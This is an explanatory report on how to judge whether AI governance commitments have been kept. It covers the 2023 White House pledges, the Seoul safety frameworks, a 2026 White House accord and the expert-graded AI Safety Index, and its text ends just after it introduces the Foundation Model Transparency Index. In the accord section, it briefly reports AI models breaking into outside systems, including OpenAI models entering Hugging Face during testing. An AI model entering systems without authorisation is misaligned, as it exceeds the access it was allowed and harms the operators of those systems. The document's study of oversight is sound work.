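# How to evaluate whether AI governance commitments have been met over short periods

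## What was promised, and what counts as meeting a promise

AI governance is the laws, institutions and promises through which governments and companies try to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. For the most capable systems, usually called frontier models, much of it rests on commitments, which are public promises by a company or government to take an action or achieve a result, whether or not they are legally binding. The first large set dates from July 2023, when seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Others followed on elections, weapons and international cooperation. Journalists, academics and campaigners already publish judgments on which of these promises have been kept, although none of the main ones is four years old yet.

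Much of the difficulty in judging whether a commitment has been met comes from its wording. On 29 September 2026, senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (below, the Joint Commitment). Its opening, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), makes each company responsible for developing its technology "safely and in a way that builds trust" among its customers and the wider public. Suppose two assessors judge one of the six companies a year later. The first finds published safety tests, a new oversight team and a growing customer base, and concludes that the company kept its word. The second finds that one of the company's AI agents broke into another firm's servers, and concludes that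 it did not. Even if they agree on every fact, they disagree about whether "safely" describes a way of working or a result, whose trust counts, and perhaps whether a break-in from before the signing should be considered at all.

### The terms of a verdict

Part of that disagreement is about outputs and outcomes. An output is something the promiser produces, such as a testing policy, a report, a law or a budget. An outcome is the change the output should bring about, such as fewer break-ins by AI agents. Outputs appear within months and leave documents, but outcomes can take years, so assessors often use a proxy, an early measurement that stands in for an outcome nobody can observe yet. The number of safety tests a company runs is a proxy for the safety of its models, and a rather weak one unless someone has shown that more testing goes with fewer accidents.

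An evaluation also needs to distinguish compliance from effectiveness. Compliance means behaving as the commitment says, for whatever reason. Effectiveness is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the commitment. A signatory (a company or state that has made a commitment) can comply fully with a promise that changed nothing, because it had already decided to do what it promised. It can also fall short of the exact terms of a promise that still changed its behaviour substantially.

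The assessment window is the period during which actions count towards the verdict, so its dates can decide the result. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. That incident counts if the window covers the whole year, but not if the window opens with the signing in September.

Once the terms are fixed, an assessor can give one of six verdicts:

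- Met: the evidence exists by the due date and covers the whole promise.
- Partly met: the evidence covers some of what the promiser undertook, or only some of the signatory's models or products.
- Not met: the date has passed, and there is positive evidence that the promiser did not do it.
- Not yet due: the date lies ahead and the promiser has not yet finished.
- Cannot be checked: the wording contains no observable condition, or the evidence sits where outsiders cannot see it.
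- Withdrawn or rewritten: the promiser dropped the promise or changed its terms. The assessor records the old wording beside the new, since a verdict on the new text alone would hide the change.

The boundary between "not met" and "cannot be checked" causes the most argument. Counting a lack of disclosure as failure has the advantage of giving companies a reason to publish, but the score then measures openness more than conduct. The scale used here keeps the two ratings separate, so a company that may well have done what it promised but has shown no evidence of it gets "cannot be checked".

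### The main commitments, 2023 to 2026

The table lists the commitments that matter most for later chapters, each with the clause an outsider could most easily check. Some companies joined after the commitments were first announced, so each late joiner needs its own assessment window. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced that Apple had joined the 2023 commitments, a year after the first seven companies, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added names in February 2025.

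| Date | Commitment | Who promised | Deadline | Most checkable clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven AI companies, later sixteen | None | Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities and limits |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | 2024, for the next meeting | Meet again in 2024 |
| November 2023 (first version February 2023) | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | The United States and the states that endorsed it | None | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep military AI within international law |
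| 16 February 2024 | Tech accord on deceptive AI in the 2024 elections | Twenty technology companies at first | The 2024 elections | Tell the public how the company handles deceptive AI election content |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Sixteen AI companies at first | The Paris summit, February 2025 | Publish a safety framework |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul | About sixty states | None | Keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |
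| February 2026 | New Delhi frontier AI commitments | AI companies at the India AI Impact Summit | None | Share anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI |
| 29 September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Six AI companies | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, both added in December | Hire an external auditor |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | AI companies that helped to draft them | None | Leave decisions to kill, convict, or deny care or liberty to humans |

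The Seoul companies each promised a safety framework, a published policy stating which AI capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. This promise is unusual in the table because the companies specified both a document and a date. Most of the dates in the other rows are for something modest. The countries at Bletchley, for example, had until the end of 2024 to meet again, and they did, in Seoul. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the same countries listed issues ranging from human rights and privacy to deceptive content and wrote that "we affirm the necessity and urgency of addressing them". No outcome could show that they had broken that pledge. Across the table, the clauses that are easy to check tend to cover outputs of limited importance, while the outcomes that made people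 want a commitment have no date or measure. An assessor who counts only the checkable clauses will therefore make the promisers look better than they should, or at least describe the less interesting part of what they undertook.

The newest row has an even more basic difficulty, because it is unclear whether anybody promised anything. King Charles III gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, then ran the confidential discussions that produced ten principles. In the launch statement carried by IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the foundation said it did not wish to prescribe a regulatory system and offered the principles as values and limits "against which we might judge our choices". Accounts of the companies' part differ. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest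 AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, relied on the BBC in naming Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the "signatories", and called the binding nature of the text unclear. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), the companies helped to draft the principles and the BBC reported their agreement, but none has formally signed, and the text contains no enforcement and no duty to report.

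The clause on human decisions is the most concrete of the ten because it requires the human decision to be a real one, not a ceremonial sign-off. But armies, courts, hospitals and insurers make these decisions, and they were not the ones who promised. An assessor could fairly test the narrower question of whether each company's terms of use forbid customers to hand such decisions to its models, and whether the company acts when customers do it anyway. The verdict on the principles as a whole is "cannot be checked" until someone establishes who is bound, and to what.

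### The Joint Commitment as a worked example

The Joint Commitment is a better subject, because named companies signed it and each of its four promises describes an action. A decidable test specifies what evidence, by what date, would show whether a commitment was met. To write one, an assessor splits the promise until each piece contains a single action, settles which legal entity must perform it, replaces each adjective with something an outsider could observe, names the document or event that would decide whether the promise was met, and sets the date. The assessor should write the test before the evidence arrives, since anyone who already knows what a company did will be tempted to fit the test to it.

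The natural date for judging these promises is 29 September 2027, a year after the signing. The accord's text has no dates, but the White House supplied some in a statement on 3 December 2026, after its AI task force met the companies. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. These dates can serve as milestones within the year. The same statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI, for which Elon Musk had signed, so a test has to specify which company's team and board it assesses. It also has to give a separate verdict on each promise for each of the six signatories.

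The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the four promises word for word. In the first, each company undertakes to "implement robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. "Robust" is the word that defeats the assessor. Company law offers a way round it. Since January 2026 the boards of companies that apply the UK Corporate Governance Code have had to declare each year whether their material controls were effective, and to describe any that were not, as Mondaq's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements* explains. The code contains no list of material controls, so each board draws up its own, and the auditor need not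 give an opinion on the declaration, only check it for inconsistency with the accounts and with what the audit turned up. That is a light regime. Even so, it replaces an adjective with a dated statement that later events can contradict. Borrowed for AI, it gives this test:

> By 29 September 2027, the company has published a list of its controls for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats in training and deployment, and its board has declared in writing whether each control worked.

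The first promise has a second half, in which the company undertakes to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is an outcome, and it needs a test of its own:

> Between 31 January and 29 September 2027 none of the company's models entered an outside system without authorisation.

Starting on 31 January is generous to the companies because it gives them time to set their standards. A stricter assessor would start at the signing. The evidence would be incident reports from the company, complaints from victims and court filings. A single confirmed break-in yields "not met", because the commitment uses the word "ensure". A year without reported break-ins yields "cannot be checked", because an outsider cannot tell whether there were none or they went unreported. The number of unreported break-ins may be large, since Common Dreams cites an Axios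 report that Anthropic and OpenAI alone were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Only an auditor with access to the companies' logs could rate a year without reported break-ins as "met".

The second promise is to "empower an internal team" that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any faults. It is easy to establish whether the team exists, but judging whether it has power requires knowing what happens when it objects to something the company wants to do, which companies rarely publish.

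> By 29 September 2027 the company has named the team's head, published a charter giving the team access to models and logs and the authority to delay a release, and reported how many faults it has fixed of those the team found.

The test requires companies to publish a charter, which they never promised to do. A team with no published powers therefore earns "partly met" rather than "not met".

In the third promise, the companies agree to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether their controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. Having an outside group spend a week trying to make a new model misbehave is useful, but it does not meet this promise, because it tests the model rather than the company's controls. The accord sets no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although the signatories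 agreed to meet regularly and develop standards.

What "independent" should require is harder to settle. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a small field in which the companies hold most of the bargaining power. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release and got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, AEF-1, puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 or more. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies, yet has disclosed that its access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. A rule that excluded every tie would probably exclude nearly everyone competent to do the work. Disclosure is the more practical condition:

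> By 29 September 2027, an outside body that the company has named has completed at least one assessment of the company's controls and has published the assessment's scope and main findings, the time and access the body had, its fees, and its other business with the company.

An assessment with an undisclosed conflict of interest would count as "partly met".

The fourth promise is to "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor. It is the easiest of the four to check for listed companies, because they already publish who sits on their board committees.

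> By 29 September 2027, the company has named the committee's members, none of whom are its employees, and has confirmed that the committee had reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor when it met.

The December milestone is weaker than the September promise. The White House said the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, so a company whose committee never met could still claim that it had tried. The test therefore follows the September wording, in which the companies committed outright to designate a committee and give it a job.

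None of the White House's deadlines had arrived by 4 December 2026, so publication of the internal controls, the internal team, the auditor and the board committee are "not yet due" for all six signatories. The promise that models will not enter other systems and the opening sentence about safety and trust "cannot be checked" at present.

Few steps are on record. The companies attended the December meeting and accepted dates. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are expanding their work with outside evaluators. Anthropic has gone furthest, agreeing to have staff from the consulting firm Accenture work inside the company with access like an employee's. NPR notes that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms, and that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release. Anthropic announced the agreement in mid-September,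 before it signed the Joint Commitment, so Accenture's work cannot count as an effect of the accord, though it can count towards compliance in 2027 if it covers the company's controls.

### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce it

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing it. LaCasse describes the December dates as binding but adds that no one knows what would follow a missed deadline. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeats an argument made by some lawyers and commentators that the companies, by making their promises in public, may have given the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, grounds to punish those that break them.

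The argument relies on an existing law, the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive practices in commerce. A company's claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The law does not require a company to hire an outside auditor, but a company that falsely tells the public it has one may have deceived the people who bought its product partly for that reason. On this view, a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once it is public, without a new statute. The Cato Institute favors this arrangement because it leaves companies free to choose their methods and auditors.

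The same analysis contains most of the doubts. Nobody has settled which agency or document would determine whether controls are "robust", whether a favourable audit would protect a company from a lawsuit, or what sanctions the government could impose. The Cato Institute worries more about arbitrary enforcement than weak enforcement, since an executive branch with no defined limits could penalise a company with little justification. It is also unclear whether the FTC would act. Asked about AI misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with it, and Duball points out that he did not mention the FTC. Even if the FTC did act, a first offence under the general ban on deception ordinarily brings an order to stop rather than a fine.

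The argument also applies only to those who made the promise. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A laboratory founded next year will not have signed either. The Cato Institute acknowledges that courts might eventually treat the accord as an industry standard that binds everyone, but only after litigation.

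For the six that signed, the strength of a case would depend heavily on the clause. A deception claim needs a statement definite enough to be false. "We have hired an external auditor" is such a statement from 31 December 2026 onwards, and a claim to have named a board committee could become one. A lawyer would struggle to prove that controls were not "robust", for much the same reason an assessor would.

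## Scoring companies from their public documents

An outsider can start checking whether a company has kept a promise by reading what it publishes, such as technical reports and policy pages. This requires no permission, and other people can check the result against the same documents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments this way. It also gives the reason for every score, so readers can see where the method works and where it goes wrong.

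### From eight promises to 480 judgments

The White House text mixes actions the companies would take with general reasons for taking them, and it doesn't specify how much of an action is enough. The researchers therefore split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes/no question tied to a verbatim excerpt. For example, they made four indicators from the seventh commitment's promise of "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children". To earn the point for trust and safety teams, a company's documents had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Scoring all sixteen companies required 480 judgments.

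The researchers first collected each company's main documents, such as research papers, product policies and model cards (short descriptions of a model's uses and limits). They then used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done under each indicator since the start of 2023, and read the pages it linked to. They excluded leaks, press reports, outside analyses and anything published after 31 December 2024. The July 2023 signatories therefore had seventeen months to produce evidence and the September 2023 signatories had fifteen, but Apple, which joined in July 2024, had only five, which partly explains its low score.

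Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers looked only at the company's flagship (o1 for OpenAI, Nova for Amazon). The promise on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, covers all major releases within the commitments' scope. A company that tested its flagship well and several other models badly could therefore earn full marks, even though that record would be "partly met" on the six-verdict scale.

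Two of the authors scored every pair independently, each giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the other 117 until it reached a decision. If each scorer gave a point in just over half the cases, as the final scores suggest, they would agree about half the time by chance, so 76% is only roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The authors attribute the disagreements to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents. They also refined their criteria as disagreements came up, so they settled some criteria after seeing the evidence. Publishing the criteria and all 480 justifications partly remedies this, because critics can rescore any item.

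The authors did the scoring themselves, whereas the AI Safety Index used an outside panel. The authors' procedure gave companies no chance to see draft scores and respond. Responses would probably have changed some zeros, because the authors acknowledge that companies often bury relevant documents or take them down. For an earlier assessment in 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six answered. This gave her the companies' side, but she relied on their brief accounts of their own actions.

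### What the scores show

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%). Together the sixteen companies earned 256 of 480 points, an average of 53.3%. Wang and colleagues give 52% in their abstract, but 53.3% is the better figure because it matches the table of individual scores. The discrepancies are larger for some companies. For example, one version of the paper gives Microsoft 83% in the text and 73% in the table. Gaps of a few points between companies and the order of the top four are therefore not very reliable.

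The averages for the eight commitments range widely.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23%, or 17% without automatic points for Palantir |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
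| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The 92% score for watermarking (marks or records that identify AI-generated media) is misleading. At least seven companies, including Anthropic and IBM, earned all four points because their flagship models produced no audio or images. Palantir also got full marks for securing model weights because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Because the yes/no scale had no "not applicable" option, at least 32 of the 256 points, or one in eight, came from promises that did not apply. Excluding those cases lowers the companies' total score to 224 out of 448, or half.

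The average score also depends on weighting. Every indicator counts the same, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts 3.5 times as much as rewards for reporting flaws, with two. If each commitment counts equally instead, the average falls to 49%.

The six highest scorers are the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe frontier development. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Forum membership was itself enough to earn two of the rubric's 30 points, for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Those two points add about 7 percentage points to a company's score, so they don't explain most of the gap. Earlier signatories also scored higher, though the scores alone are not enough to establish that signing was the cause.

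A point does not prove that a company kept its promise, either. Where the commitments were vague, the researchers gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

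The scoring standard also varied between companies. Google earned the point for reporting its model's limitations with a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI's report on o1 described several safety challenges, but the researchers withheld the point because it did not describe limitations comprehensively. Either decision is defensible alone, but together they suggest that the same evidence could earn different scores. This is a more serious problem for ranking companies than for describing the industry.

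### What a zero means

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards, so the companies promised to protect proprietary, unreleased weights. The researchers looked for evidence that each company stores its weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. These three indicators required 48 judgments across sixteen companies, and the researchers found evidence for eight. That gives the 17% average in the abstract, where eleven companies score zero. The score tables include Palantir's three automatic points, which raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero.

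A zero here means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. If the 40 judgments without evidence are treated as unknown, the score becomes a range:

- At the low end, none of the undisclosed safeguards exist, and the companies have 8 of 48, or 17%.
- At the high end, all of them exist, and the companies have 48 of 48, or 100%.

OpenAI's score on this commitment could be anywhere from 67% to 100%, Google's from 33% to 100%, and Adobe's from 0% to 100%. Ranges this wide don't show whether the industry protects its models badly or protects them well without disclosing it. For most companies, the right verdict on this commitment is "cannot be checked".

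The commitment on public reporting is different because the companies promised to publish. They earned 72 of 112 points, and most of the 40 missing points are evidence of failure, provided that the search was thorough and the model fell within the commitment's scope. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so an original signatory could argue that it never covered a modest new model. The September text instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

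By the same reasoning, the study's overall average lies between 53% and 92% if zeros count as failures only under public reporting and as unknown everywhere else. The upper limit is too generous. A bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, does little good if outsiders have not heard of it, so a company's silence about one is fairly strong evidence that none exists. Counting the 21 zeros on the bounty commitment as failures lowers the upper limit to 87%. Counting them this way is still a judgment call, because some bounties are open by invitation only.

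Companies also received zeros for quite different reasons. Salesforce had reported nineteen internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them, because nothing showed that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Palantir got a zero because the researchers found no evidence at all. Stability AI scored zero for securing its model weights, although it releases weights openly and the promise never covered released ones. A more useful scoring sheet would record "some evidence, incomplete", "no evidence" and "does not apply" separately, even if the published total stayed the same.

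Wang and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, which is that the companies never promised to disclose what they did, except under the commitment to public reporting, and that secrecy about security can be legitimate. They answer that these were prominent public promises by companies that say they favour transparency, and that using only the companies' own disclosures is fair because each company controls its score by deciding what to publish. They add that at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so others could presumably disclose more without weakening their security.

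This is a good argument for asking companies to publish more, but a careful company with a small communications department can still score lower than a careless one that documents everything. The last part of the reply has another problem. Anthropic earned its point for insider threats only by indicating in a policy document that a programme exists. Other companies could easily do the same, but outsiders would still not know whether any of the programmes work.

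### Two counts of the Seoul safety frameworks

Missing disclosure should matter less for the Seoul commitments, because the companies promised a document. According to the text the UK government published, each safety framework should focus on severe risks and show how the company has met eight paragraphs of promises. An assessor only has to check whether the document exists and what it contains. Even so, two organisations that assessed the same companies reached results that seem to conflict.

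The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, took 10 February 2025 as the deadline and released its Seoul Commitment Tracker nine days later. It found that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project also found that the risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which companies say they would act, were vague and incomplete at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

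METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is simpler and only lists which companies have published a framework, including ten of the original sixteen. The Midas Project's tracker found that ten companies fell short, but they are not the same ten. Meta and xAI published frameworks and still fell short, while Mistral AI had published none and fails both tests. If all ten on METR's list had published by the time of the tracker, at least four of them must have fallen short, because only six companies fully met The Midas Project's criteria.

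The results are compatible because they answer different questions. Checking whether a company published a safety framework takes one document and almost no judgment. To check whether it met every component, an assessor has to divide the commitments into parts and decide whether the document deals adequately with each, so a company can pass the first test and fail the second with the same document. On the six-verdict scale, Meta would get "met" for publishing a framework and "partly met" for the Seoul promise as a whole.

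A middle course is to check whether a framework contains certain elements without judging how good they are. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) does this for nine elements. All twelve frameworks then published describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a process for updates. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven state an intention to bring out models' full capabilities in testing, although a threshold is of little use if the tests underestimate what a model can do.

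Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. xAI's has six, lacking conditions for halting development, a commitment to full testing and a schedule for evaluations. A framework can include an element without making a firm promise. Meta's, for example, includes security measures against theft, but only so far as they are "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Someone using a checklist would count this as a security measure, while a stricter reader could say that Meta has promised to protect its models when doing so suits its business.

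Timing also explains some of the difference. The Midas Project judged companies days after the deadline, and an earlier version of METR's list marks xAI's framework as a draft. The later version omits that label, so someone who reads only that version may conclude that xAI met its deadline with a finished document. Anyone checking whether a company met a deadline therefore needs a copy of the evidence as it stood on that day.

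That earlier list had eleven published frameworks, and Nvidia's made it twelve. METR still counted twelve in December 2025, the latest count available as of late 2026. The number of signatories had grown from sixteen to twenty by that December, so 60% had published one. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a safety framework for its on-device AI, but METR counts neither as a safety framework for severe risks. An assessor who accepted both would get 70%, so it helps to state which documents qualify before giving a percentage.

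A newer count would also need to account for the law. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind. A company covered by the law may therefore publish one because it has to, not because it promised to. This doesn't change whether the company met its commitment, but it makes the count weaker evidence of what voluntary promises achieve.

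*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice found among its peers would reach 54%, three times the median of about 18%. It also found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or determine whether it had done it. The commitments inside the frameworks are most of what matters in the Seoul promise, so much of that promise cannot be checked.

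### Self-reports under the Hiroshima Process

One way to reduce the number of unknowns is to ask every company the same questions. The G7 countries' Hiroshima Process produced an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with eleven commitments on matters such as risk management, data protection and transparency. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary reporting framework in which developers answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code, and it publishes their answers. Companies did not sign the code in the way they signed the White House commitments.

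The main benefit of asking companies direct questions is that an assessor can interpret silence more easily. When Wang and colleagues found nothing about insider threats at a company, they could not tell whether it had no programme, had not thought to mention one, or had described it on a page they missed. A company that leaves a direct question about its security blank has at least chosen not to answer. The answers also put evidence in one place, which would have spared the researchers much of their searching. They similarly recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing the actions taken on each promise.

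But a questionnaire cannot establish that the answers are true, or that the actions described fulfil the promise. The second problem arises easily. In their own accounts of their White House commitments, Meta and Salesforce each judged themselves more favourably than Wang and colleagues did, without needing to say anything false. Meta claimed to have fulfilled its promise to share information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues had already credited that material under public reporting, and they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure as sharing. Salesforce cited its bounty programme as an incentive for outsiders to find flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

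Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments is a better model for such reports, because it lists each commitment, including those in the G7 code, beside the actions the company says it took. Readers can then dispute whether a particular action fulfills a commitment. An entry this specific may be enough to decide whether the company met a commitment if outsiders can look up the output, such as a public bounty or a published test report. For the security of model weights, an entry shows only what safeguards the company claims to have, and someone with access to its systems would have to check that they exist.

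## Repeated expert grading, and pledges rewritten between gradings

Checking documents against yes/no indicators can show that a company has a safety framework, but not how good the framework is, beyond a few hints. Judging quality requires experts, and if they grade the same companies every few months, their grades might also show which companies are improving. The main attempt at repeated expert grading is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition since late 2024.

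### How the panel reaches its grades

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside reviewers, mainly academics in machine learning and AI governance, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall score.

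Reviewers chose their own weights within a domain. One reviewer could let outside testing decide the grade for risk assessment, while another counted all six indicators equally. This uses the reviewers' expertise, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C came from general agreement or from a mixture of As and Fs. Wang and colleagues did publish how often their two scorers agreed.

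Reviewers grade companies against an absolute standard of good practice, not against their promises, so a company can fail without having promised anything or get a C despite keeping every promise. Some indicators concern commitments, including the one made at Seoul, but others concern a company's relations with the institute or its views on policy. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A company that kept every promise could still lose ground because it disagrees with that statement.

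Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute, which publishes the grades, has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. A strict panel would lower every grade, and this bias matters more for the claim that a company is "failing" than for comparisons over time, provided the panel is equally strict in each edition.

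Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises open-source developers. Its customers can download its models and build in whatever safety controls they need, and it argues that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This is a reasonable complaint about indicators based on the assumption that the developer controls how people use a model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

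### What a six-month change can show

The table shows the latest scores beside those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (December 2025). The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change since winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
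| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 (F) | none |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped from just above 2.3 to just below, though the institute's table gives the new grade as C and its text gives it as C+. A change this small could easily come from the grading itself. Neighbouring letter grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart. If three reviewers graded a domain and one of them lowered OpenAI by 0.3, its overall score would fall by 0.3 ÷ 3 ÷ 6, or about 0.02. Two such changes would account for OpenAI's whole drop, and one would more than account for Anthropic's.

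The panel also changed when Robert Trager of Oxford joined it. Nothing suggests that he is stricter than the others, but a seventh reviewer who graded everything half a point below the other six would lower every score by 0.07, which is as much as Google DeepMind's score fell. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't correct for this by comparing only the reviewers who took part both times.

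Any statement about the industry depends on which companies are graded. The average score fell from 1.56 in winter to 1.27 in summer, but the summer edition added Mistral, which scored poorly. For the eight companies in both editions, the average fell to 1.39, so adding Mistral produced about two fifths of the apparent decline.

Changes to the indicators were smaller. The institute kept 35 and added two, on major safety incidents and military use, both in the current-harms domain. Meta's grade in that domain fell from D+ to D-, and one reviewer cited a jury finding against the company over children's safety. Meta may have behaved worse in those six months, or the panel may have given more weight to Meta's record because the new indicator drew attention to it.

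Grades for documents that stayed the same give a rough check on how much the grading drifts. xAI's safety framework dates from August 2025, before the winter edition, yet the company's grade for safety frameworks fell from D+ to D. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company got a C+ both times. Reviewers may fairly expect more from an old framework as models become more capable, but a lower grade then reflects a higher standard rather than a change in what the company did.

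Larger score changes are more informative when a dated event explains them. Meta published a new, more detailed framework in April 2026 and its score rose in four of the six domains, so its improvement is fairly convincing. xAI's score fell by half a point, which is too much to attribute to one reviewer, but some of the decline may reflect missing information because xAI did not return the institute's survey, for the first time. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved within a year. It seems unlikely that its safety practices changed that much, since it had no published safety framework in 2026 and got an F for frameworks in both of the last two editions.

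The longer series is a little more reliable. Anthropic got a C in the first edition, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+, and Meta got an F, according to the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. All four have higher grades now, but the top three companies made all their gains before 2026.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A second repeated measure shows how an assessor can go wrong by extending a trend from two good readings. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led team scores developers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots) on how much they disclose. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering topics such as training data, computing power and the wages of people who label data.

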